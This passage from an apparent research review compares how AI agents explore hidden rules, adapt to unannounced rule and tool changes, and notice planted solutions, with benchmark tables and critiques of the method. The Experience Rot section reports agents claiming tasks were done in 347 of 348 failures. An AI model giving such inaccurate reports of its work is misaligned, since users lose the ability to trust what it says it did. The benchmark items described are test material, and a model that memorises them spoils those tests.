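| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77.6% | 39.0% | 6.2% | 78.1% | 86.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.6% | 37.5% | 4.8% | 52.4% | 81.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 51.0% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.3% | 62.5% | 60.0% | 41.0% | 68.1% |
| Hy4 preview | 62.4% | 29.4% | 1.4% | 27.1% | 64.8% |
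| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 58.1% | 45.2% | 22.9% | 39.5% | 67.1% |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 38.6% | 23.8% | 4.8% | 61.4% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.9% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 37.6% | 51.4% |

(网易 gives slightly higher best scores for the top two, 89.0% and 88.1%, presumably from another version of the results.)

Thinking for longer did not make up for the lack of experiments. When the systems had the same number of turns but no feedback from the sandbox, they all finished between 0.5% and 11.0%. Kimi K3 had correctly stated 16 rules from the worked examples, but after four rounds of thinking without new evidence it stated only one. It had earlier explained why 32 came out as 59 (32 XOR 27) and 9 as 60 (9 XOR 53), but by the last round it cited the same two results as evidence that integer values were unstable.

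The amount of text a system processed while exploring is also a poor predictor of its score. In their best runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash processed 10.85 million tokens and Grok 4.6 only 0.5 million, but Grok scored higher.

In AlienLogic, the systems started higher, at 33% to 52%, because much of ordinary logic still works there. Their best runs ended between 58.1% and 83.8%.

### The probe that exposed two rules

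Two of AlienCode's rules concern positions in a list, and 51 of the 70 tasks involve at least one of them. PLUCK takes one item from a list, and CARVE takes several consecutive items. In many programming languages position 0 is the first item, and in some −1 is the last. AlienCode shifts these positions up by one, so PLUCK returns the first item at position 1 and the last item at position 0.

GPT-5.6 Sol exposed both shifts with a single call in the first round of its best run. It made the list [1, 2, 3, 4] and requested the following:

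| Request | Manual predicts | Sandbox returns |
|---|---|---|
| Items at positions 0, 1, 2 and −1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 1, 2, 3 |
| A stretch of three items | [2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3] |

The experiment was well designed. Every item in the list was different, so each result could have come from only one position. A single wrong item could have had many explanations, but four positions were enough to show a consistent shift. Without the XOR rule Sol had learned earlier, the results would have been very confusing, because it had to write 27, 26, 25 and −28 in the program to get positions 0, 1, 2 and −1.

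After that round, Sol's list of correct rules had grown from 8 to 28, and its score had risen from 11.0% to 81.0%. The same pattern appears in other runs. Accuracy jumped by at least 30 points between consecutive tests 13 times, and in 12 of those cases the agent had just stated the CARVE rule correctly for the first time. Zhang and colleagues call the pair keystone rules and say that success in AlienCode depends on them, though they acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

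Sol's results suggest that the two keystone rules are given too much credit for its improvement. On the 51 tasks that use them, its accuracy rose from 9.8% to 79.1%. Combined with its overall scores, this implies that accuracy rose just as much, from about 14% to 86%, on the 19 tasks where neither rule matters. Sol learned 20 rules in that round, and the others evidently mattered too. An agent that runs one good experiment probably runs several, so finding the keystone rules may partly be a sign that it is exploring well in general.

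### Knowing a rule without being able to use it

An agent can learn more about its environment and still perform worse. In Kimi K3's worst run, the model listed 10 correct rules after the first round, and 14, 19 and 22 after the next three. But its score peaked at 15.2% after the second round and then fell to about 5%.

One task was to write a function that returns the last item of a list. By the end of the run, Kimi had learned that PLUCK at position 0 does this and that it had to write 0 in coded form. It wrote 27, which is correct at the top level. But inside a function, AlienCode reads 27 as 46, so the program looked for an item far beyond the end of the list and crashed. In another run, Kimi wrote 53 and passed. In the failing run, Kimi had stated the function rule correctly before it started exploring, but it never stated the rule again. Since 69 tasks need that rule, the other 22 were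 of little use.

Across the AlienCode runs, agents solved 70.9% of tasks when their final list correctly stated every rule the task needed, and 34.3% when at least one needed rule was missing or wrong. Together with the average scores, these figures imply that about half of all correct answers came from agents whose lists had a needed rule missing or wrong. An agent may copy a pattern from a working program without being able to say why it works, so its list is only a rough guide to what it can do. Kimi's best run, for instance, reached 81.0% a full round before it stated the function rule.

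### Being given the rules

In AlienLogic, agents that received the complete rules without exploring scored 93% to 97%, and no run that explored scored as high. In AlienCode, the median score with the rules was only 51.7%, so a typical system still failed about half the tasks even with nothing left to discover. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents are limited by discovering the rules in AlienLogic and by using them in AlienCode.

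In AlienCode, neither discovering the rules nor being told them has a clear advantage on average. Comparing each system's average exploring run with its score when given the rules, five of the ten systems did better by exploring and five did better with the rules, with a median of 42.1% for exploring. The paper reports that discovering the rules is better, but it uses the best of three exploring runs. By that measure, seven systems did better by exploring, GPT-5.6 Sol by 19 points.

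The evidence that exploring gives agents useful practice is stronger. Agents that explored first and then received the complete rules beat the same system given only the rules in 26 of 30 cases, by a median of 14.5 points. This comparison counts every run and gives both sides the same rules, so neither picking the best run nor knowing more of the rules can explain the gap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 12.9% with exploration alone, 37.6% with the rules alone and 51.4% with both. Exploring had apparently taught it something about writing AlienCode programs that it couldn't use until it had the rules. Seed2.1 Pro, however, did worse with both than with the rules alone. In AlienLogic, exploring first added nothing, but agents that already score 95% have little room to improve.

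### Finding out what is forbidden

The AlienLogic scores also show which rules the agents failed to discover. The rates at which systems correctly identified unprovable theorems are consistent with 25 of the 70 tasks having unprovable theorems. If so, Claude Opus 5's best run proved about 99% of the provable theorems but recognized only 40% of the unprovable ones, which accounted for almost all its lost marks. Grok 4.6 had the highest overall score, with about 80% on provable theorems and 90.7% on unprovable ones. The other nine systems recognized only 40% to 60% of the unprovable theorems.

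Restrictions are hard to find by experiment. An accepted proof shows that a series of steps is allowed, but an agent learns that a step is forbidden only if it tries the step and the checker rejects it. Even then, it has to work out whether it hit a hidden rule or made an ordinary mistake. An agent that mostly tries proofs it expects to work will therefore learn very little about what is forbidden. This weakness largely disappeared when agents were given the rules.

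An agent can also find a restriction and later lose track of it. One theorem had the premise "p and not p" and asked for a proof of an unrelated claim. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, but here the proof would have to use the premise twice, once for "p" and once for "not p", and AlienLogic forbids that. After one round, Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered that no proof existed. It then came to believe it could get around the restriction by copying the premise onto a new line. This works if the premise is a single statement such as "p", but the checker won't copy an "and" statement. Gemini applied the workaround too broadly, got the theorem wrong in every later test, and by the end listed the workaround as a rule. Its score in that run peaked at 63.8% after the first round and finished at 58.1%.

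Six of the 30 AlienCode runs and three of the 30 AlienLogic runs finished at least 3 points below an earlier score. Further exploration can lead an agent to abandon a correct conclusion, though stopping early risks missing rules.

### The same system on another try

Kimi K3's three AlienCode runs scored from 4.8% to 77.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's range was nearly as wide. Effort doesn't explain the spread, since every AlienCode run used between 45 and 48 of its 48 tool calls. Luck in answering the test questions doesn't explain it either, since when the same agent answered the same tasks three times, its scores had a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points.

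Some systems were much steadier. Qwen3.8-Max stayed between 60.0% and 64.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol never finished below 72.9%. But five of the ten systems had at least one run that ended below 7%, about where an agent with no feedback would finish. Each system had only three runs, so even the steady ones may do worse in further runs.

Progress also comes in large jumps. In each system's best AlienCode run, a single round accounted for 45% to 92% of the total gain. For GPT-5.6 Sol it was the first round, while Seed2.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made their largest gain in the last round and were still improving when the budget ended. Some of the gap between good and bad runs may therefore reflect timing, and a few of the failed runs might have succeeded with a fifth round.

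Zhang and colleagues nevertheless rank the systems by their best run, because one success is enough to show that a system can explore effectively. They acknowledge that this doesn't measure reliability, since a system with one strong run and two failures can outrank one that does fairly well every time. They therefore also publish the mean and worst scores, and compare systems only on equal numbers of runs. Each system's best score comes from a single complete run, because combining the best answer to each task from all three runs could give a total higher than any agent achieved.

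These are reasonable grounds for the choice, which is a common one. *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, from the British research funding agency ARIA, also gives each model three attempts at each virtual world and reports the best. For another test in the same project, ARIA uses 50 attempts per model to see how much the results vary.

Ranking systems by best run or by mean score does affect some conclusions, though. By best run, the ten systems' rankings in AlienCode and AlienLogic have a correlation of only 0.35, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that exploration ability depends on the setting. The correlation rises to about 0.68 with mean scores, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.8-Max and Grok 4.6 are the top four in both worlds. Ten systems are too few for a precise estimate, but the mean scores make a general ability to explore look more plausible.

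The best result from three runs is relevant to an agent's user only if they can tell which run was best. In AlienCode, a program can check this. But if three agents searched the shared drive and reported different totals for March, the user might have no way to know which one had found the Lisbon ledger.

### Do agents learn more from their own experiments?

The most interesting claim in the paper is that exploration works best when the system designs its own experiments. To test this, the researchers compared three conditions in AlienCode:

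| Who chooses the probes | What the agent sees | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, as it goes | Results of its own probes | 66.0% |
| The same system, in its earlier best run | A replay of those probes, with their results | 40.7% |
| A program, by random sampling from templates | Results of one fixed series of probes, the same for all systems | 5.7% |

The replaying agent still reads each result and records its hypotheses, but no longer decides what to test. Since the sandbox always returns the same result for the same program, the agent gets the same evidence as the best run. Nine of the ten systems did worse with the replay, and the median drop across all ten was 17.1 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to agents no longer designing the experiments themselves.

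The 66.0% figure is the median of each system's best run out of three, while each replay is a single run. Runs of one system vary so much that the best of three would beat a single run by a wide margin even if the two conditions were equally good. The median of the systems' mean scores is 42.1%, only 1.4 points above the replay, so most of the 25-point gap could come from selecting the best run.

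The nine-out-of-ten result is also weaker evidence than it looks. If designing the experiments made no difference, the replay would amount to a fourth run of the same kind, and the best of the other three would still beat it three times out of four. Across ten systems, selection alone would be expected to produce seven or eight wins, and it would produce nine or more about 24% of the time.

Designing experiments may still have value, because the replay has an advantage of its own. A run can turn out well because the agent chose informative probes or because it drew good conclusions from them. The replay keeps the best run's probes and has the agent draw its conclusions again. If good probes matter and it makes no difference who chose them, a replay should beat an average run. That seems to happen in AlienLogic, where single replays about tied with the best runs, whose median was 6 points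 above the median of the mean scores. In AlienCode the replays did no better than average, so agents there may lose something by not choosing the probes, which could cancel out the advantage of having better ones.

One plausible reason is that an agent that designs a probe knows what question the probe is meant to answer. On a replay, the agent sees a program full of strange numbers and has to guess its purpose, much like the agent in ARC-AGI-3 whose harness had discarded the reasons for its last move.

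Only Hy4 preview replayed its best AlienCode run more than once. Its three replays ended at 45.7%, 8.6% and 45.2%, an average of 33.2%, compared with 29.4% for its three ordinary runs, in which it designed its own experiments. However, its best ordinary run reached 62.4%, compared with 45.7% for its best replay. With only three runs of each kind and this much variation, it is unclear whether the average or the best run is the better guide.

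The replays show that much of the unreliability comes from how agents use evidence. All three agents saw the same probes and results, but one finished 37 points behind the others, so an agent can fail badly with evidence that was good enough for another copy of the same model. Kimi K3's runs also varied before any exploration. From the same ten worked examples, it correctly stated 3 rules in one run, 7 in another and 16 in a third.

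Comparing replayed probes with fixed ones is fairer, because both are single runs in which the agent chooses nothing. The replay's 35-point lead in AlienCode shows that experiments designed by an agent can be far more informative than random ones. However, the fixed probes were only one random series, and the replayed ones came from the best of three runs. In AlienLogic, the replay led by a median of 21.7 points.

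A fairer test of the main claim would replay each of a system's three runs several times and compare the averages. The researchers could also show the replaying agent the original reason for each probe. If that closed the remaining gap, knowing the reason for a probe would matter more than having chosen it.

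## Adapting when rules change without notice

AlienCode's rules stayed the same from the first probe to the last, so anything an agent had worked out correctly remained correct. In real environments, rules can change. If the Lisbon office moved its ledger in June, an agent that learned the old location in March would keep reading a file that nobody updates. Rule drift is an unannounced change to a hidden rule during a run. To cope, the agent has to doubt something it had good reason to believe.

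Wang and colleagues built AdaExploreBench (October 2026) to test this. In each of its 256 episodes, the agent has a job, such as supervising a factory's production schedule, and decides 12 batches of eight cases.

### Probes, batches and one hidden change

In the factory episode, a case is a work order described by eight numbers. The agent picks one of four actions, from mildest to strongest: keep the current sequence, resequence within the line, authorize overtime, or reroute the work. Only three of the eight fields affect which action is best. A hidden rule turns those three into a score from −1 to 1, and a higher score calls for a stronger action. The rule comes from one of four families:

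- **Additive:** the score is a weighted sum, so a high value in one field can make up for a low value in another.
- **Conjunctive:** every condition has to hold, and the weakest one sets the score.
- **Disjunctive:** any one condition is enough, and the strongest one sets the score.
- **Lexicographic:** the rule checks the fields in a fixed order, and the first decisive one sets the score.

Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 cases and see the reward each of the four actions would earn on them. These probes don't affect the agent's total reward, and the agent can skip them.

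The rule changes after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. Of the three relevant fields, one is replaced by a different field, one reverses its effect, and one keeps its role. The new rule belongs to the same family as the old one. In the main test, the best action differs between the two rules in half of the later cases.

The agent is not told when the rule changes, but the prompt warns that it may change, and only right after a batch. The prompt also defines the four families, states that some fields are irrelevant, and advises that a much worse batch means the agent's rule is wrong or out of date.

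After the agent submits a batch, the harness also deletes the cases, the chosen actions and the reasoning behind them from the agent's history. It keeps the payoffs, as well as any probes and their results. The agent can therefore see from falling payoffs that something is wrong, but it needs probes to find out what.

### A probe that exposes the reversal

In the factory episode, the best action at first depends on the remaining labor hours, the trend in the line's throughput and the expected repair time of a machine. After the change, forecast downtime replaces repair time, and the trend has the opposite effect. Suppose each field runs from −1 to 1, with these invented weights:

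before: score = 0.4 × labor − 0.4 × trend + 0.2 × repair

after: score = 0.4 × labor + 0.4 × trend + 0.2 × downtime

Resequencing is best for scores between −0.5 and 0, and overtime for scores between 0 and 0.5. An agent that repeats an old probe after the change would get these results:

| Probe (all other fields at 0) | Score before | Score after | What the repeat reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | The trend's effect has reversed |
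| Repair 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Repair time has stopped mattering |
| Labor 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Nothing |
| Labor 0.5, trend 0.5, repair 1, downtime −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Nothing, because the two changes cancel out |

The agent sees payoffs rather than scores, but the trend probe would still be hard to misread. Under the benchmark's payoff formula, resequencing yields 0.56 and overtime yields -0.30 before the change, and the two values swap afterwards.

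GPT-6 Sol had similar evidence in the real episode and still got the trend's direction wrong. Before the change, it had correctly named all three fields and their directions. After the change, it tried two cases that differed only in the trend. When the trend was 1 instead of −1, the payoff for overtime was 0.12 instead of −0.08, and the payoff for resequencing was 0.51 instead of 0.67. A higher trend now favored stronger action, but Sol acted on the opposite rule. It rerouted a work order on a line whose throughput was falling sharply, for a payoff of −0.33, when resequencing would have yielded 0.50. Its final report named the new field correctly but still had the trend backwards.

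The two probes isolated the right field but changed its value only slightly. The trend in that episode ranged from −16 to 16, so the agent had tested a sixteenth of the range, and resequencing was the best action for both probes. Probes at −16 and 16 would have produced a much larger difference.

### Calibrated accuracy

Wang and colleagues score agents by calibrated accuracy, which gives partial credit for choices that are nearly best. On each case, the worst action counts as 0, the best as 1, and the others fall in between according to their payoffs. If p is the agent's average on this scale and b is the average from choosing at random, then

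calibrated accuracy = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Random choice therefore scores 0% on average and perfect choice scores 100%. The four actions on the work order above yielded 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33, which become 0.57, 1, 0.02 and 0 on the scale, so choosing among them at random averages 0.40. If every case were like this one, an agent that always kept the current sequence would score 28%, and one that always rerouted would score −66%.

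| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Distinct probes | Old probes repeated after the change | Change recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 4.8 | 0.2 | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 7.8 | 1.0 | 13.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 12.5 | 0.1 | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 22.8 | 0.7 | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42.2 | 5.5 | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 113.4 | 16.0 | 44.5% |
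| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99.0 | 7.0 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88.1 | 10.3 | 63.7% |

A separate questionnaire measures change recognition. The agent answers it just before the change and again at the end, reporting which fields matter and in which direction. Its score depends on how well the difference between the two reports matches the real change.

The test did not include the strongest models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. Of the models tested, those that probed very little all did badly, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which probed the most, came third.

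### No change, more evidence, or more probing

To find out what limited the agents' performance, Wang and colleagues changed one condition at a time. They removed the rule change, let the agent keep its past cases and actions, or required a minimum number of probes before every batch. The table shows the effect of each change on calibrated accuracy, in percentage points. These tests did not include Gemini 3.8 Flash.

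| Model | No rule change | Past cases kept | Forced probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.6 | +5.7 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.1 | +15.9 | +2.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | +2.2 | +15.9 | +1.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +6.0 | +16.4 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +12.8 | −3.9 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +14.7 | +17.5 | +0.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 | +4.7 | −7.9 |
| Average of all seven | +5.3 | +10.3 | −1.4 |
| Average in the paper's main text | +6.2 | +9.4 | −2.0 |

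The averages in the main text match the results for six models, excluding Qwen3.5-9B. The paper also reports that forced probing raised the average number of distinct probes from 33.9 to 53.8, but those figures match a different six, which include Qwen3.5-9B and exclude GPT-6 Sol. Across all seven models, the average rose from 43.2 to 63.3. The mismatch matters a little because Sol accounts for most of the average loss in accuracy. Without Sol, forced probing changed accuracy by an average of −0.3 points. Still, it gave none of the seven models a statistically significant gain, so its failure to help isn't limited to weak models.

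Removing the rule change helped the mid-performing models most. The three weakest models had learned so little of the original rule that changing it could hardly hurt their performance.

Keeping past cases helped six of the seven models. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents reason well from evidence once they have it, but are poor at gathering it themselves. However, across the seven models, the questionnaire score for naming the relevant fields barely changed (59.9% to 60.4%), and the score for recognizing the change fell slightly, from 22.6% to 20.7%. GPT-6 Luna gained 16 points of accuracy while recognizing no more of the change than before. If the extra evidence had taught these agents the rule, they should have described it better. They may instead have looked for a similar past case and copied what had worked, which doesn't require knowing the rule.

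By the last batch, an agent could also look back on 88 old cases supplied to it, many times what Gemma-4-12B collected with its own 12.5 probes. The exception, Qwen3.8-27B, relied on the old cases so heavily that it cut its own probes from 42 to 17 and almost stopped repeating earlier probes.

Wang and colleagues infer that the agents choose uninformative probes, because forcing them to probe more did not help, while more evidence did. They acknowledge that they did not measure how informative the probes were. Alternatively, some agents may have learned from the extra probes without acting on what they learned. Under forced probing, Qwen3.8-27B's change recognition rose from 25.9% to 38.7%, but its accuracy rose by only 1.0 point.

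Research on bandits suggests a more selective kind of forced probing. A good bandit algorithm soon stops trying options that have looked poor, so it can miss a change in one of them. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) addresses this by making the algorithm try certain options at a set frequency. These options are chosen so that any detectable change alters at least one series of results that the algorithm monitors. AdaExploreBench specified only how many probes an agent had to make, so an agent could meet the requirement with probes like the last two in the repeat-probe table and never see a difference.

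### What the agents failed to notice

Six models were well above chance before the change. On the first batch after it, they lost an average of 26.9 points of calibrated accuracy. They recovered only partly, and in the last two batches they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

GPT-6 Sol was one of the six, yet its overall score was only 0.6 points higher in the test without a rule change. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain to Sol already being near its ceiling. But if the rule change lowered Sol's score by at least 6.9 points until the end of the episode, removing it should have raised the overall score by more than 0.6. Perhaps Sol's accuracy falls late in an episode even without a rule change. Sol also made far fewer distinct probes when the rule stayed the same, 57 instead of 99, and may have stopped refining its guess at the rule too soon.

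In 36.3% of the episodes with both questionnaires completed, the agent gave identical reports before and after the change. The figure was 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna, 21.9% for GPT-6 Sol and 12.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of these agents may have noticed their payoffs fall without finding the reason. Many agents also had an incomplete rule to begin with. Only 23.8% of reports from before the change listed exactly the right three fields, and an agent cannot notice that a field has stopped mattering if it never knew the field mattered.

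Agents missed reversals more often than replacements. They identified 33.5% of individual field removals and additions but only 10.8% of reversals. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because credit for a reversal requires the right direction both before and after the change, while credit for a removal or an addition requires only one direction. Counting a replacement only when the agent identified both the removal and the addition lowers that rate to 24.5%, still more than twice the rate for reversals. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the corresponding rates were 65.2% and 27.7%.

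One likely reason is that an agent looking for what went wrong will try fields it had dismissed, and so find the one that now matters. To find a reversal, it has to question a field it thinks it understands. Failing to do so resembles the fixation on early assumptions in UltraHorizon, except that here the assumption was right at first.

### Repeating an old probe

Repeating a probe is a controlled experiment because the inputs are the same and the payoffs contain no noise. Any difference in payoff must come from a change in the rule. With a new probe, the agent can only compare the result with its own prediction, and a wrong prediction may mean that it had the rule slightly wrong from the start.

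Within a given model, agents tended to recognize changes better in episodes with more repeated probes (correlation 0.37). This does not show that repeating probes improved recognition, because an agent that already suspects a change has more reason to repeat old probes.

Across models, the correlation is much higher, at 0.86, but it mostly reflects how much each model probes. A model that made 60 probes before the change has more to repeat than one that made three. After adjusting for this, the correlation falls to 0.45 and is no longer significant with only eight models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated more probes than Gemini 3.8 Flash but recognized much less of the change. Repeating a probe produces the evidence, but the agent still has to compare the new result with the old one and give up the old belief, which Sol failed to do in the factory.

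The prompt tells agents to avoid redundant probes, such as repeating the same case. This is good advice while the rule is fixed, but it may have discouraged the most useful method once the rule could have changed, which is to repeat an earlier case and check whether the result is different. Nobody has reported how the agents perform without that instruction.

Two other approaches have helped agents relearn. Sawyer and colleagues found that regular summaries let some older models relearn the Alchemy game's chemistry after it changed unexpectedly. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that writes its beliefs as explicit rules and runs experiments to test them. In a small grid world, this agent, using Claude Haiku 4.5, did about as well as an ordinary agent in the first episodes after an unannounced rule change. Its lead was largest once it had established the new rule.

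### How hard is it for people?

AdaExploreBench has no human score. Three people rated 40 episodes for plausibility, giving the scenarios an average of 4.95 out of 5 and the reversals 4.09, but they did not play the episodes themselves. Someone who already knew the rule would score 100%, but it is unclear how close a careful person could get with 16 probes before each batch.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is a simpler test of the same kind. The player matches cards by color, shape or number, learns only whether each match was right, and has to notice when the rule silently changes. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reported that every model tested scored well below people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) found that the best models matched or beat its 11 human participants when the cards were described in text.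 So the better models can switch rules when there are only three or four to choose from and they are told clearly whether each move was right. AdaExploreBench has eight fields, four families and two simultaneous changes, and its payoffs are harder to interpret.

The benchmark is still artificial, which limits what its scores mean. The rules are tidy formulas, every change combines one replacement with one reversal, and agents cannot see their own past decisions, as most deployed agents could. Probing also carries no penalty, whereas an agent at work has to decide whether checking is worth the time. The benchmark is best for comparing conditions, because each one uses the same 256 episodes.

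### Many difficulties at once

An earlier test shows why that kind of comparison matters. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (February 2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka put five models in a grid game with hidden rules, a limited view, noise and changing conditions. The agent sees only the 5×5 area around it, with up to 20% of the cells misreported. It must collect three key fragments and leave through a door within a step limit, such as 200 steps. Some tiles follow a hidden rule. Touching one with high energy produces a key half the time, but touching one with low energy next to a hazard creates another hazard.

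Every 25 steps, the "weather" can change how reliable actions are and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps, the game may move the agent elsewhere, and at step 100 the agent's movement or sensing gets worse. Gemini 3 Pro won 50% of games on the 6×6 grid and 38% on the 10×10 grid. GPT-5.2 won 48% on the smaller grid and 26% on the larger one, and Qwen3-235B won one of 150 games.

These results are weak evidence of how well agents adapt to change. On the smallest grid, the four stronger models' winning runs took 23 to 43 steps on average, so many of them included at most one weather change. Even on the largest grid, the average win came before step 100. The agents also had notice, since the prompt warned that the environment could shift and the event log recorded shifts when they happened. The standard map has two key fragments and two rule tiles, so even a perfect player would lack a third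 key in a quarter of games unless the map happened to contain extra fragments or rule tiles.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka isolated some of the difficulties, but they ran only five games per setting, so each game counts for 20 percentage points. They report that GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it was moved every ten steps, perhaps because the moves showed it more of the map. That explanation is plausible, but the result could easily be luck. Luck could also explain much of the change in the leading models' ranking between grid sizes, which they attribute to how well each model's strategy suited the conditions. With 50 games each, differences of around 10 points could be due to chance.

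### Tools that change quietly

Rule drift also happens in ordinary software. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, only one of which worked at a time. The working group changed without notice during a 90-turn session. Failed calls returned a failure message, so agents had clear evidence of the change. After a change to a group that had never worked before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did not call the working group in 57% of turns. GPT-5.5 completed 87% of turns, but mostly by calling several groups each turn, and only a quarter of its calls went to the working group.

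Ye then added an instruction to reuse whatever had last worked and to switch after a failure. On a scale where 1 means using only the working group after every change, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, while the two weaker models barely improved. The stronger models could evidently follow a sensible switching policy but did not adopt one without the instruction.

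Agents often get no error message when a rule changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models schedule an event with a calendar tool, then renamed the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The service still accepted requests with the old name but ignored that field, so it saved an event with nobody invited. Across several kinds of change, with complete documentation available, agents new to the tool succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%. The 49% was for cases where the agent could see the tool's current definition, including the new field or value. In 347 of 348 failures, the agent reported that the task was done. Announcing the update barely helped. Reading back the saved event helped, but took more than twice as many calls to the model.

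In AdaExploreBench, falling payoffs give the agent a reason to investigate. The calendar agent has no such reason unless it checks its own work, and experience made it check less. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before their first attempt.

Telling the agent what has changed can help considerably when it has not already learned the old rules during the run. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) altered one condition that a successful solution to a command-line task had relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5% on one set of tasks and from 88.8% to 79.7% on another. Stating the change in the instructions recovered a substantial part of the loss across the seven models. The altered conditions were in place from the start, so they contradicted the agent's general expectations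 rather than anything it had learned during the run.

Agents can also miss a change they could easily find because they don't look for it. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) asked eight leading models with web search whether particular public figures were still alive, and at high reasoning effort nearly all were right at least 96.5% of the time. When asked instead to suggest, for example, veteran computer scientists who could write a foreword, the models often recommended someone who had recently died. On these requests, accuracy with each model's own search tool was a median of 27.5 points lower. In most set-ups, more than three quarters of these failures occurred because the model never checked whether the person was alive.

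The most recent evidence, on stronger models and longer use, comes from *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo et al., November 2026), which tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on sequences of 16 to 32 related tasks with unannounced changes along the way. The agents kept notes between tasks. After the first task that a change affected, no model had correctly recorded more than 37.6% of what its notes now needed to include. This figure overstates the failure to revise, because the agents had never learned some of that information. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 74.0 over all tasks but 39.1 on the first task after a change.

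Its notes still helped considerably, since it averaged only 24.8 without them. The calendar agents would have done better without memory, probably because the only call they had stored was the one that changed. In Huang and colleagues' environments, each change left much of what the agent had learned valid, and the difficulty was identifying which part to discard.

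## Seeing unexpected information and ignoring it

The calendar agents in the previous section got no error message, and few looked for a problem. Agents can also fail when they have already seen the information they need. In April 2026, Engländer and colleagues placed a complete answer to each task in the agent's environment without mentioning it. Most agents came across the answer, but many ignored it. The researchers say these agents lack environmental curiosity, which they define as the ability to recognize and investigate unexpected but relevant observations.

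### Planting the answer

The method, solution injection, works on any benchmark that has reference solutions. Engländer and colleagues used three:

- **Terminal-Bench** has command-line jobs such as processing data or administering a system. They put the answer in the agent's working folder as a file called solution.sh.
- **SWE-Bench Verified** asks the agent to fix real reported problems in code repositories. They added the same kind of file.
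- **AppWorld** has everyday errands in simulated apps for email, music, payments and so on. The agent types commands to a program whose help text lists the apps. They added a command called "solution", with a description stating that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

They tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and Cohere's Command A Reasoning, which they had fine-tuned on terminal tasks. None was among the strongest models of the time. Each agent attempted every task ten times.

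One AppWorld task was to text the user's roommates and friends who had no Venmo account. Gpt-oss-120b first opened the help text, as its prompt required. In its reasoning, it copied the list of apps, with "solution" between "simple_note" and "splitwise", and decided that it needed the phone app. It read the help for that app, then for searching contacts, then for logging in. It never ran the "solution" command, which would have given it the whole answer.

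### Counting who saw it and who used it

If an agent makes n attempts at a task and interacts with the planted solution in c of them, then for that task

interaction@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts interacts with the solution, and the reported figure is the average over all tasks. Discovery@k uses the same formula, but c counts the attempts in which the solution appeared in the output of one of the agent's commands.

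Suppose an agent interacts with the solution in 4 of 10 attempts. Interaction@1 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. For interaction@3, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 20 of them include no attempt with an interaction, so the result is 1 − 20/120 = 0.83. The more obvious calculation, 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78, underestimates interaction@3 on average because it treats the observed 40% as the agent's exact rate.

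| Benchmark | Model | Saw the solution | Interacted with it | Interacted, of runs that saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
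| | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the description in 97.54% of runs and called the command in 0.53% (consistent with 556 and 3 of 570 runs). Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs, even under the best conditions. That is true of gpt-oss-120b, but on Terminal-Bench the other two models interacted with the file in well over half of the runs in which they saw it.

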